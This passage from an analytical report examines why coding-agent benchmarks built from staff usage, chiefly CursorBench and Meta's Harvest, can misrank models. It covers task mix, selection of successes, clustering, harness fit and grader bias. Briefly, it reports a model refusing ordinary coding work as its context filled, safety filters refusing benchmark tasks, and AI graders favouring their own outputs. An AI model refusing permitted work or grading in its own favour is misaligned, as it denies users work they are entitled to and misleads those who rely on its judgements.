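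One can also calculate this 7.6-point shift directly by multiplying the difference between the two shares of each task type by the house model's lead on that type, then adding the products. Bug fixes contribute 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 points, new features −0.1 × −5 = 0.5, and large restructuring −0.3 × −13 = 3.9. If the house model had led by 8 points on every type, the products would have added up to zero, and changing the mix would not have affected its lead. To know whether a staff test ranks models correctly for other users, one therefore needs the models' results by task type as well as both sets of shares.

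In this example, 40% of the work would have to change type to turn one mix into the other. The house model's lead varies by 21 points across types of work, from 8 points ahead to 13 behind, so the difference in mix can't shift its overall lead by more than 40% of 21, or 8.4 points.

Shifts of this size would matter on a real leaderboard. In November 2026, Cursor listed Gemini 4 Neon first on CursorBench 4.1 with 63.7% and Gemini 4 Carbon second with 60.4%, a gap that is also 3.3 points. Only 7.2 points separated first place from fourth. The example's solve rates and shares are invented, so it doesn't show that Cursor's order is wrong for its customers. But the spread between task types is plausible, since the gap between machine-reported and human-reported bugs in Google's test was wider than any in the table.

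### Reweighting, and why it failed for Microsoft's staff

If the company knows its customers' mix of tasks, it can correct the scores by replacing the in-house shares in the formula with the customers' shares and keeping the solve rates from the staff test. In the example, this would give exactly the right outside scores.

Microsoft tried something similar with Windows long before coding agents existed. Before releasing Windows Vista, it gave test versions to outside volunteers (beta users) and to its own employees, then used the volunteers' crash rates to predict how reliable the finished product would be. In the results, applications seemed to crash and freeze more often with each new version, even though the team had made thousands of improvements (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2011, *Predicting the Reliability of Mass-Market Software in the Marketplace*).

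The cause was a change in how people used their machines, because people who did more with their computers had more failures. Of the machines with an early test version, 45% ran only one to three applications that hadn't come with Windows, and 6% ran ten or more. Shortly after the release, 6% ran one to three and 44% ran ten or more.

Xue and colleagues sorted the machines into ten groups by how many applications people ran and how long the machine was on. They then resampled the beta machines, counting some more than once, so that each group made up the same share of the sample as it did of machines after release. The apparent decline in reliability disappeared. The error in the predicted crash rate fell from 48.5% to 21.9%, and the error for freezes from 50.6% to 12.6%.

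A related Microsoft study, *Characterizing the Differences Between Pre- and Post- Release Versions of Software* (Li, Kivett and colleagues, 2011), examined more ways in which users might differ, covering 18 characteristics in data from millions of Windows users. The five most important included the number of applications people ran and whether the manufacturer had installed Windows before selling the machine. All five differed between beta users and later customers, and adjusting for them made the predictions about 59% more accurate.

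Both results concern outside volunteers, however. Xue and colleagues say they had evidence that reweighting didn't work for Microsoft's own employees, though they give no figures. The reason they offer is that Microsoft had standardised its employees' hardware and software. The whole Windows organisation, for example, ran the same antivirus product. Counting some of those machines more than once would give more weight to heavy use, but every copy would still have the same antivirus product, so a fault that appeared only alongside a competing one would never show up.

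The Windows results are about crashes rather than failed coding tasks, so they don't show how large the error in an AI test would be. But the reason for the failure seems to apply fairly well to AI tests. Reweighting assumes that a bug fix from the staff is about as difficult for the model as one from a customer. If all the staff's bugs are in one codebase, with one set of tools, a bug fix from the staff may be a poor substitute for one from a bank, however much weight it gets.

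Users can also differ within a task type. In its study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic had a model rate each user's expertise in the task at hand. It counted a session as a "verified success" if the user seemed to get what they wanted and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher did so in 28–33%. The comparison holds constant the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and the user's broad occupational group. Staff are rarely novices at the product they work on, so reweighting by task type would not remove this difference.

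The gap is partly due to measurement, since experts may be more likely to run tests or commit their code, which leaves evidence of success. The rates of at least partial success, a looser measure, are 77% for novices and 91–92% for the others. Some of the remaining advantage would also disappear in a single-prompt test, because an expert can't correct the agent partway through.

### Work the staff never do

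Reweighting can't correct for a type of task that the staff never do. Suppose the staff in the example did no large restructuring jobs. The company might know from its customers' usage that these jobs make up 40% of their work, but it would have no solve rate for them. Bug fixes and new features contribute 36 points to the house model's outside score. Restructuring could add between 0 and 40 points, so the full score could be between 36% and 76%. The rival's could be between 35.1% and 75.1%.

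If the company left restructuring out and scaled up the other two types to fill the gap, the house model would score 60.0% and the rival 58.5%. The house model would appear ahead even after the adjustment, when it is actually 4.3 points behind.

A type of task that staff do only occasionally causes a milder version of this problem. If the test's 132 tasks follow the in-house proportions, about 13 are large restructuring jobs. After reweighting, those 13 tasks determine 40% of the score, so a couple of lucky passes could raise it by 6 points. Reweighting can make the score less biased, but it would also widen the house model's 95% margin of error from about 8 points either way to about 12.

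### Why more staff tasks don't help

A company might hope to overcome all this with volume, since its engineers produce thousands of sessions. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an identity in 2018 that shows why that hope fails. It breaks the error of any sample average into three factors:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the target population that the sample includes, and σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the outcome across the population. When a model either solves each task or doesn't, σ is at most 0.5. The correlation between being in the sample and being solved, across all tasks in the population, is ρ (rho).

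Meng's formula follows from the definition of covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. Each task gets two numbers. The first is 1 if the task is in the sample and 0 if it isn't, and the second is 1 if the model solves the task and 0 if it doesn't. The covariance of these numbers equals f times the error of the sample average, and it also equals ρ times the product of their standard deviations, √(f(1 − f)) and σ. Setting the two expressions equal and dividing by f gives the formula. The derivation requires no assumption about how the sample was chosen, so the formula holds for both random and biased samples.

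In a random sample, ρ differs from zero only by chance. The difference is typically about 1/√N, where N is the number of tasks in the whole population, whatever the sample size. When the selection favours tasks that the model can solve, ρ can be much larger, and even a ρ that looks tiny can cause a large error. Suppose the target population contains a million tasks, the staff did 10,000 of them, and the company tests the house model on those 10,000. The model scores 62.5%, but its true solve rate across the million is 50%. Here f is 1%, the square root is about 9.95 and σ is 0.5, so an error of 12.5 points requires a ρ of only 0.025, which is too weak a correlation for anyone to notice by looking at the tasks.

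A random sample of 16 tasks from the whole population would have a typical error of √(0.25 / 16), which is also 12.5 points. The company's 10,000 tasks therefore give about as accurate an estimate of the model's solve rate among outside users as 16 random tasks would.

### Sampling error and clustering

Small tests have the opposite weakness. Even if Meta's engineers were perfectly typical of the target population, a test of 132 tasks would leave a good deal of uncertainty. For a solve rate p and n independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is about:

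1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With a solve rate of 58% on 132 tasks, the 95% margin of error is 8.4 points either way. Running each model several times doesn't remove this uncertainty. Jha and colleagues ran every model three times on Harvest and plotted the highest and lowest results, but the spread between those runs measures only how consistent a model is on the same 132 tasks. A different 132 tasks from the same engineers could produce a different score.

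Comparisons between models are usually more precise than the scores themselves, because an unusually hard task tends to lower both models' scores. The precision depends on d, the fraction of tasks that exactly one of the two models solves. For two models with similar scores on n tasks, the margin of error on the gap is roughly 1.96 × √(d / n). If d is 20%, that is 7.6 points for 132 tasks, and establishing a lead of 3.3 points would take about 700 tasks. Harvest can therefore separate its best model from its worst, which are 15.3 points apart, but not rank its top three, which are within about a point of each other. Jha and colleagues warn against ranking those three.

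These margins assume that the tasks are independent. Tasks from the same engineer often aren't, because one person tends to work on the same part of the code and phrase requests in the same way. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of tasks from each engineer and r is the correlation between the results of two tasks from the same engineer. The effective sample size is the number of tasks divided by the design effect. If 22 engineers supplied six tasks each and r were 0.2, the design effect would be 2. The 132 tasks would be equivalent to 66 independent ones, and the margin of error would rise from 8.4 to about 12 points.

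In practice, some engineers would supply many more tasks than others. The formula then needs a larger m, which is the sum of the squares of the engineers' task counts divided by the total number of tasks. Suppose five heavy users supplied 16 tasks each and 52 colleagues supplied one each. The average is only 2.3 tasks per engineer, but m is about 10, the design effect is 2.8, and the margin of error is 14 points. Such uneven counts are quite likely if a company samples its logs without limiting how many tasks come from each person. Among Cursor's users, for example, someone at the 90th percentile generates about 13 times as much code as the median user.

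A company's engineers share a codebase, tools and habits, so the company is itself a cluster. If we treat it as a random pick from all the companies the score should describe, the same formula applies, with every task in a single cluster. As the number of tasks grows, the effective sample size approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation between tasks from the same company. If r is only 0.02, the effective sample size can't exceed 50, however many engineers take part. The company can't estimate r from its own sessions alone, because that requires results from at least one other company.

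## Are the tasks easier or harder than work elsewhere?

The tasks in a staff-usage evaluation can be easier or harder than other people's work, depending on how the company picks them. Keeping jobs that an agent completed will probably make the test too easy, while looking for jobs that agents got wrong will make it too hard. The staff also affect the difficulty, because they decide what to give the agent.

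For at least one model, both of the main staff tests are harder than a leading public one. In Cursor's harness, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 75.8% of SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test made from issues in several programming languages, but Cursor reports only 58.2% for it on version 3 of CursorBench. Jha and colleagues also report 58.2% for Opus 4.6 on Harvest. Difficulty may not be the only reason for the gap, since the graders differ and the model may have seen some of the public answers. The gap also doesn't show how staff tasks compare with customers' work, which matters more to most leaderboard readers.

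### Does a bigger change mean a harder task?

Cursor cites the size of its tasks as part of its argument that they are realistically difficult. The median reference solution in CursorBench changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual. Harvest's median is 39 lines, but its mean is 697.8. One of its 132 solutions is 77,879 lines long, and without it the mean would be about 109. Jha and colleagues attribute the largest changes to agents. Much of a change that size may be generated or moved code, which isn't necessarily hard to produce.

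Studies disagree about how well size predicts difficulty. *MobileDev-Bench* (2026), a test made from issues in mobile apps, found the strongest link. The median reference solution was 7 lines for tasks that models solved and 106 for tasks they didn't, and models solved almost nothing above 50 lines. That limit can't apply everywhere, because Opus 4.6 scored 58.2% on CursorBench, where the median is 181 lines. Even if it solved every task below that median, it must also have solved about one in six of the longer ones.

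*Kozuchi Agent* (2026) found that success fell less steeply with patch size on SWE-bench Verified. Its agent solved 81.7% of the tasks where it changed one to four lines, and 41.7% of those where it changed more than 100. However, the line counts come from the agent's own patches, and an agent that has misunderstood a problem may write more code. Patch size explained only about 4% of the variation in success, and its effect was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for other factors.

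*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) identified 12 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified that have simple solutions but that none of 19 agents solved. It compared them with 25 simple problems that every agent solved, and no measure of the solution's complexity separated the two groups. One of the 12, from the Python plotting library matplotlib, has a three-line solution. An agent tried to stop a resolution setting from changing, while the correct fix lets it change but stops the program from saving the new value.

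Some of those 12 tasks may be broken rather than hard. Their tests were in 1.58 files on average, compared with exactly one for the solved group, and OpenAI's audit found that many of the problems its model kept failing had tests that went beyond the description. But the researchers compared 90 features and found five statistically significant differences, when chance alone would produce four or five.

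How far a change reaches may be a better guide to its difficulty than its length. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, ran six agents on 2,487 tasks from five public tests. They measured how much of a project's folder structure each reference solution touched. They also measured how central the changed code was, based on its links to other files, how often recent commits had touched it, and its complexity. Agents tended to succeed on changes that touched fewer folders and less central code. By that standard Harvest may be slightly too easy, because Meta often can't reverse a change to files that its engineers have since edited heavily.

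FeatureBench, one of the five tests, also shows why long tasks aren't necessarily hard. Every task involves restoring at least 100 deleted lines of code, but most tasks keep the names and inputs of the missing functions as hints.

*OmniCode* (2026) scores each task by adding the number of files changed, the number of separate edits, and a tenth of the number of lines. Its C++ tasks score highest, then Java, then Python. Agents also had the most trouble with C++ and the least with Python. This is weak support for the formula, because three languages would fall into the right order by chance one time in six.

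Opus 4.6 got the same score on CursorBench and Harvest, even though CursorBench's solutions are more than four times as long. The difference in length is therefore fairly weak evidence of which test is harder.

### Quick for a colleague, slow for a newcomer

Difficulty also depends on what the person or agent already knows about the code. METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, tested this on its own staff's work in 2025. It took five issues from an internal repository, split one in two, and compared how long the code's maintainers and outside contractors took to complete them.

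METR reports that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Only four tasks have times for both groups, with ratios from about 5.7 to 18.6. Maintainers took 35 minutes in total on those four tasks, and contractors took 356 minutes, about ten times as long. Two of the contractors' four solutions also fell short of full marks, with one earning only a quarter of the marks, so the times probably understate the gap.

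The agents in the study (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, all now old) performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. The task maintainers found simplest was writing comments in ten Python files. It took them about five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes, and the agents failed it in about 30 attempts. METR now applies the same idea to its main test. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new hire or freelancer, not for someone who knows the project.

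In the same 2025 study, METR rated its other tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unfamiliar situations and limited resources. Each one lowered the agents' success rate by about eight percentage points, after accounting for task length.

Engineers know things about their code that an agent doesn't, so a request that an engineer thinks of as a five-minute job may be one that would take a newcomer an hour and a half. This makes staff tasks harder for an agent than they look to the employees who select them. It doesn't make them harder than customers' tasks, because engineers at a bank, for example, also know their own code better than an agent does. An agent is less of a newcomer to well-known public projects, because models have trained on their code. This may explain part of the gap between Opus 4.6's public and staff scores.

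### Staff choose what to delegate

People tend to give an agent the work they expect it to do well. Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment that this habit disrupted. To measure how much AI speeds people up, METR (2026) paid 57 open-source developers to submit tasks from their own projects, then decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. But 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

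That percentage refers to developers, not tasks, and METR believes that only a minority of tasks are missing. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour after its first study, which probably made people choosier. Still, it considered the new results unreliable. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among the ten developers from the first study and 4% less among the 47 new ones, but both margins of error included zero effect.

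The tasks that METR lost are the kind that would be common in an agent's logs. A staff-usage evaluation built from those logs instead lacks the work that people preferred to do themselves. Some of METR's developers also said they took on different tasks when they had an agent, to make use of its strengths. Logged tasks are therefore probably easier for an agent than engineering work as a whole.

However, customers also choose what to delegate. If a score should describe the work they give to agents, the test's tasks should be about as hard as theirs. The developer's staff probably attempt harder tasks because they know the tools better, and OpenAI's workers run far more agents at once than its customers do. The same test could then be too easy as a measure of all programming and too hard as a measure of what customers ask for.

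### Keeping the successes

Meta's pipeline keeps only requests that led to merged code, some of it written by the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a broader selection. For example, to test a tool that drafts small maintenance changes, a company should include accepted changes and a representative set of rejected ones.

A simple example shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose the incumbent model, the one staff were using when the company recorded their sessions, has an 80% chance of solving each easy request and a 20% chance of solving each hard one. If half the requests are easy and half are hard, its true solve rate is 50%. Out of 1,000 requests, it solves an average of 400 easy ones and 100 hard ones.

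If the company keeps only those 500 successes, the test has 400 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. On a fresh run, the incumbent will solve about 320 of the easy tasks and 20 of the hard ones, for a score of 68%. If the company keeps only the failures, the test has 100 easy tasks and 400 hard ones. The incumbent will solve about 80 of each, for a score of 32%.

A rival with the same chance of success as the incumbent on every task gets the same scores, so the ranking is still right. But if the rival is strong where the incumbent is weak and vice versa, the two models still tie at 50% on the full set of requests, while on the tasks the incumbent solved, the rival solves only 80 of the 400 that suit the incumbent and 80 of the 100 that don't.

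| Tasks in the test | Incumbent | Rival with the same strengths | Rival with opposite strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Only the incumbent's successes | 68% | 68% | 32% |
| Only the incumbent's failures | 32% | 32% | 68% |

The general formula for a model's expected score on the incumbent's successes is:

score = m + C / s

Here m is the model's solve rate on all requests, s is the incumbent's, and C is the covariance between the two models' chances of solving each task. To derive the formula, let p be the incumbent's chance of solving a task and q the other model's. The company keeps each task with probability p, so the average of q among the tasks it keeps is the average of p × q divided by the average of p. The average of p × q is m × s + C, and dividing by s gives m + C/s. For the incumbent, C is the variance of its chances. In the example, each chance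 is 0.3 away from the average, so the variance is 0.09. Dividing by s, which is 0.5, gives 0.18, the 18 points the incumbent gained.

A rival also falls behind if its strengths are unrelated to the incumbent's rather than opposite to them. Its C in the formula is then zero, so it stays at 50% while the incumbent rises to 68%.

Real pipelines are less extreme, because engineers finish some of the agent's failed attempts by hand and merge the result. If the company kept every task the agent solved and a quarter of those it failed, the incumbent would score 61% and the rival with opposite strengths would score 39%. Leading models also tend to fail the same tasks, so most pairs of models are probably closer to the middle column of the table than to the last.

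The best model solves 58.2% of Harvest's tasks, which suggests that the benchmark's selection is fairly mild or that something else offsets it. One would expect a higher score if agents had already completed every task. But the engineer may have written part of the solution, since the log shows only that they kept some of the agent's code. Some tasks could also be harder than the original request because they lack the engineer's uncommitted edits.

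### Keeping the failures on purpose

OpenAI has built tests in the opposite way, though from customers' conversations rather than staff usage. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes Production Benchmarks, a test set that measures how often a model produces content that OpenAI's policies prohibit. OpenAI introduced it because models were nearing the highest possible scores on an earlier set. It built the new set around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

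The same document shows why a company might want a test made of difficult cases. OpenAI also took a random sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, from users who allow it to use their data, and had the new model rewrite the last reply in each. From this it predicted about 8.6 violations of its harassment policy in every 100,000 replies. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 replies has about a 92% chance of containing no violations, so it would be nearly useless for comparing two models. A set of difficult cases can reveal differences with far fewer prompts, but it can't show how often problems occur.

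Building a test from a model's past failures can also exaggerate progress. In the example above, the incumbent originally failed every task in the failures-only test but scores 32% when run again. If a new model also scored 32%, a company that compared it with the incumbent's original zero would see a large improvement where there was none. Running both models afresh avoids that mistake, but a new model with unrelated strengths would still score 50% against the incumbent's 32%, even though the two are equally good on the full set of requests.

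Builders can sometimes check whether their selection made the tasks easier or harder. For *RealSWE*, researchers kept 381 of 1,229 public tasks and compared them with the 848 they had dropped. The tasks they kept weren't easier for agents, smaller, or more concentrated in a few projects. They could check this because the dropped tasks still had working tests. Meta dropped some requests because no test could grade them, so it can't make the same comparison for those.

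### Scores from different versions

A staff-usage evaluation also gets harder over time, because engineers delegate larger jobs as agents improve. Cursor says the median task in CursorBench 3 is more than twice as large as in the first version. Its developers have also started to delegate more long-running commands, experiment monitoring and data analysis. As a result, the same model can score much lower on a newer version.

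The table shows scores from four versions of CursorBench. Labels such as "Max" and "High" are settings for how much effort a model puts into a task.

| Model | 3.1 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 Max | 72.9% | 70.5% | | |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | 56.1% | 27.7% | |
| GPT-5.5 High | 62.6% | 58.4% | | |
| Opus 5 Max | | 70.0% | 46.6% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | | 67.2% | 41.7% | 40.9% |
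| Sonnet 5 Max | | 61.5% | 34.1% | |
| Sonnet 5.5 Max | | | 55.5% | 54.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon High | | | 52.9% | 56.5% |

Cursor (2026) scored its own model, Composer 2.5, slightly higher than GPT-5.5 High on version 3.1 but 2.3 points lower on version 3.2. Differences this small may be noise, as Cursor warns.

The move to longer problems in version 4.0 made a much larger difference. In Cursor's results, Opus 5 Max lost a third of its score and Composer 2.5 lost half. Because models lost such different amounts, you can't convert old scores into new ones by subtracting a fixed number of points. The tasks also took more steps. GPT-5.6 Sol Max averaged 48 per task on version 3.2 and 99 on version 4.0.

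The ranking changed again on version 4.1, where Cursor reported that Gemini 4 Argon High gained 3.6 points and passed Sonnet 5.5 Max, which lost 1.1. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* lists Grok 4.7 at 48.6% on version 4.1 and 46.3% on version 4.0, but the rivals' scores beside it are from version 4.0, so only the 46.3% is comparable with them.

The highest score on Cursor's leaderboard was 72.9% on version 3.1, 70.5% on 3.2, 57.8% on 4.0 and 65.4% on 4.1. AI improved a great deal at programming during 2026, although these scores would suggest the opposite if plotted as a single series. If engineers always delegated up to the limit of what an agent could do, the solve rate on their requests might stay the same however good agents became. To measure progress, a company has to run old and new models on the same tasks.

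Such breaks are easier to see in Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work. Its maintainers removed eight tasks, fixed 19 and changed the computing resources available to agents. They numbered the new version 4.0 instead of 3.1 to signal that the changes were large enough to affect comparisons with earlier scores. Cursor, by contrast, added new categories of problem in versions it numbered 3.1 and 3.2.

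### Tasks that every model solves, or none

A test separates models better when more of its tasks are moderately difficult for them. On Harvest, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro form the top tier, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 trail by clear margins. Jha and colleagues classed a task as easy if all five models solved it in all three runs, medium if two to four did, and hard if one or none did. They found that the models either consistently solved or consistently failed a substantial fraction of the tasks.

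Tasks that all the models solve, or that none do, don't help distinguish the models. Suppose that all five models always solve 45 of the 132 tasks and never solve another 40 (the 45 and 40 are invented figures), leaving 47. Every model would then score between 34% and 70%. The best model's 58.2% is about 77 tasks, or 32 of the 47, and the worst model's 42.9% is about 57 tasks, or 12 of the 47. On those 47 tasks alone, the gap between them would be about 43 points instead of 15.

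Dropping the other tasks would widen the gap and its margin of error by the same factor, so the larger gap would look more convincing without being better evidence. The company would save time and money, though, which it could spend on more tasks of medium difficulty. Terminal-Bench's maintainers removed two tasks because every model in the latest generation had solved them five times out of five.

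A better supply of such tasks may be one reason models' scores differ more on CursorBench than on some public tests. In Cursor's harness, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 are 27.9 points apart on CursorBench 3 but 11.7 points apart on SWE-bench Multilingual.

Jha and colleagues consider Harvest's top score of 58.2% a sign of a ceiling effect, meaning that some tasks are too easy to separate the best models. But 58.2% leaves plenty of room for improvement unless many of the remaining tasks are impossible. Some of the tasks that every model fails are probably just hard, and will become useful as models improve. Others may have a test that checks for something the engineer never mentioned, or may depend on edits that the agent can't see. The scores are the same in both cases, so somebody has to read the failed tasks to tell them apart, as OpenAI's reviewers did for SWE-bench Verified.

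## Does the test favour the builder's own model and tools?

Cursor sells access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but it also develops its own line of models, called Composer, and scores them all on its own test, CursorBench. Composer 2, released in March 2026, got 61.3% on version 3 of the test, compared with 58.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9% for GPT-5.4.

A staff-usage evaluation can favour the company's model even if nobody intends it to. The model may be better adapted to the harness than its rivals are, and the reference solutions or the grader may favour code that resembles the model's.

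### Training and testing in the same harness

Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor trained it further on code and then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens behaviour that earned high rewards. Cursor ran those attempts in a copy of its harness, and kept a second deployment of its production servers so that tools such as code search would work in training as they do for customers. It also penalised clumsy use of the tools, such as writing a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. CursorBench runs on the same infrastructure and in the same harness.

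Rival models were trained to program using other tools. For some of them, Cursor lists two scores on public tests, one from its own harness and one that the model's developer reported.

| Model | Public test | Cursor's harness | Developer's figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.0% | −7.9 |
| GLM-5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 66.9% | 73.3% | −6.4 |
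| Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.8% | 76.2% | −2.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 75.8% | 77.8% | −2.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Terminal-Bench | 64.8% | 77.3% | −12.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Terminal-Bench | 66.5% | 75.1% | −8.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 50.8% | −3.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | Terminal-Bench | 60.5% | 62.2% | −1.7 |
| GLM-5 | Terminal-Bench | 59.6% | 56.2% | +3.4 |

Eight of the nine scores are lower in Cursor's harness. The exception is on Terminal-Bench, where GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored higher in Cursor's harness. GLM-5 scored lower there on SWE-bench Multilingual.

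The harness can't be the whole explanation, though. OpenAI's safety filters refused five Terminal-Bench tasks for GPT-5.4 and three for GPT-5.3 Codex, and Cursor scored each refusal as zero. Since the test has 89 tasks, refusals could account for up to 5.6 of the 8.6 points that GPT-5.4 lost, but at most 3.4 of the 12.5 that GPT-5.3 Codex lost. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor adds only a one-line request to solve the issue, with no advice about writing or running tests. A developer that gives its model such advice would probably get a higher score.

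Developers' own figures also tend to be high. Anthropic reported 65.4% for Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, but the model scored 58.0% on the test's official leaderboard when run in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. This 7.4-point gap is unrelated to Cursor.

The figures for Kimi K2.5 are the most revealing, because Cursor built Composer 2 from that model. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scores 8.6 points more than Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's harness, but only 0.7 points more than the score Moonshot reports for Kimi K2.5. On that test, Cursor's training may have done little more than recover the points Kimi K2.5 lost in an unfamiliar harness. On Terminal-Bench, however, Composer 2 leads by 14.4 points in Cursor's harness and still leads Moonshot's figure by 10.9, so most of that gain must come from something other than recovering lost points.

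### How Cursor adapts the harness to its rivals

Cursor adapts its harness to other companies' models. Heule and Katz say in *Continually improving our agent harness* that the company spends weeks doing this for each new model it gets early access to. For example, OpenAI trains its models to edit files with patches, while Anthropic trains its models to replace one string of text with another. Both companies' models can use either method, but they reason for longer and make more mistakes with the unfamiliar one, so Cursor gives each model the format it trained with. Cursor also writes separate prompts for different providers and model versions. When one model began refusing work as its context window (the text it can take in at once) filled up, Cursor reduced the problem by changing the prompt.

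Heule and Katz's examples are mostly about OpenAI and Anthropic. If Cursor puts less work into Kimi and GLM models, that would help explain why they lost the most on SWE-bench Multilingual.

This tuning can also raise a rival's score on the staff test itself. Cursor uses CursorBench to judge changes to the harness, and its staff try out each new model and report what goes wrong. Cursor attributes part of Claude Fable 5.2's score to better prompts and a better harness, according to Anthropic's documentation as cited by LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results. A newer model may therefore beat an older one partly because Cursor tested it in an improved harness.

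Outside measurements suggest that Cursor's harness works well with at least one rival model. Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index averages three tests and scores each pairing of model and harness separately. Artificial Analysis' *Claude CodeとCursor CLI*, a comparison page in Japanese, gives Opus 4.7 at medium effort 45 points in Cursor's command-line harness and 40 in Claude Code. Artificial Analysis' *Cursor CLI vs. Opencode*, which uses an earlier version of the index, gives the same model 60 in Cursor's harness and 65 in OpenCode, an open-source alternative.

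These five-point gaps reflect more than the quality of the tools. At the same effort setting, Opus 4.7 averaged 13.6 minutes and $2.68 per task in Cursor's harness, compared with 6.3 minutes and $1.68 in Claude Code. It may have scored higher in Cursor's harness simply because it worked for longer.

The most useful experiment would be to run Composer in someone else's harness and measure how much its score drops. Outsiders can't do this because Composer 2.5 is available only through Cursor.

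### Meta's comparison of two harnesses

Meta compared two harnesses on Harvest, and the advanced one did better than the basic one in every configuration. Its extra tools included code navigation, error checking and internal knowledge search. With Opus 4.6, searching took up 31.4% of tool calls in the basic harness and 13.4% in the advanced one, leaving a larger share for planning and checking changes.

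Meta's context files, which are developers' notes, raised the solve rate by 6.4 points in the basic harness but not in the advanced one. They worked partly by pointing the agent to specialised test runners and data lookups that it otherwise never used. Jha and colleagues also found that sessions that hit the step limit fell from seven to four, although runs took about 32% longer.

The size of the gain is uncertain. If the runs with and without notes had different outcomes on 15% of the 132 tasks, the margin of error would be 6.6 points, slightly more than the gain. But the explanation makes sense, and it matters for any company that uses staff tasks to compare its own tools with outside ones. Tools that come with knowledge of the company's code should do better on those tasks than they would elsewhere. An outside harness might do as well if it had the right notes.

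A harness could also change how the models rank. In the Harvest runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro made 56% of its tool calls through the command line, while GPT-5.4 relied more on search, which made up 37% of its calls. Their scores were within about a point of each other. Poor search tools would presumably have hurt GPT-5.4 more, although Jha and colleagues didn't test this.

### Reference solutions written with the incumbent

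When an engineer accepts an agent's code, the agent's approach becomes the reference solution. Where several answers are correct, the incumbent model's answer is then more likely to resemble the reference. This advantage adds to the one already described, that a test made of a model's successes tends to suit its strengths.

Suppose that two models each produce correct code for 60% of tasks. The grading wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers that resemble the reference solution and 20% of those that don't. Among the correct answers, 70% of the incumbent's resemble the reference but only 40% of the rival's do. The incumbent would score 54.3% and the rival 51.6%. The general formula for the false lead is:

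false lead = solve rate × difference in resemblance × difference in rejection rates

Here that is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.15, or 2.7 points. These figures are invented, but a 20% rejection rate is plausible. According to *DeepSWE Is a New Coding Agent Benchmark*, Datacurve audited SWE-Bench Pro and found that the benchmark's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions. Datacurve was promoting its own alternative, so it had an interest in finding faults.

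This bias helps the incumbent, which isn't necessarily the builder's own model. Cursor's engineers can use any model their product supports. If they wrote much of the accepted code with Claude, the bias would help Claude models rather than Cursor's own Composer. None of the five models in Meta's published Harvest results is Meta's own, so those results can't favour a Meta model, though one of the five could still have been the incumbent.

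### Tests and AI graders

Automated tests reduce this risk because they check only how the code behaves, so a long, oddly formatted answer passes if it works. But VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* explains that in evaluations like SWE-bench, the tests come from the same change as the reference solution. If an agent wrote both the code and the test, the test may require function names that the agent made up. Harvest could contain such cases because Meta keeps tests that the engineer's change edited, and some of those changes were written largely by agents.

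Cursor's AI grader doesn't depend on such tests, but it may have biases of its own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) studied how models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 graded news summaries, and found that the better a model was at recognising its own writing, the more it favoured that writing. Those models are old and a news summary is very different from a code change, so the effect may be a different size in CursorBench. Cursor's leaderboard doesn't name the model that grades CursorBench, so readers can't easily guess whose model would benefit.

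The grading criteria may also favour Composer. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* reports that Cursor judges whether code follows a project's existing abstractions and engineering practices, as well as whether it works. In training, Composer 2 earned rewards for correct, concise code that followed software engineering principles, with extra rewards for coding style and communication. If Cursor's engineers chose both the rewards and the grading criteria, they trained Composer to meet their own taste and then tested it against that taste. Customers who share that taste would benefit from this, but others might not.

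Changes in grading rules can reorder models even when the questions stay the same. In SWE-Atlas-QnA, one part of the Coding Agent Index, an agent explains how some code works and an AI judge checks the answer against a list of criteria. In June 2026, Composer 2.5 scored 72% and GPT-5.5 at medium effort scored 75%. Artificial Analysis then stopped giving partial credit and required an answer to meet every criterion. Under the new rule, Composer 2.5 scored 31% and GPT-5.5 scored 28%.

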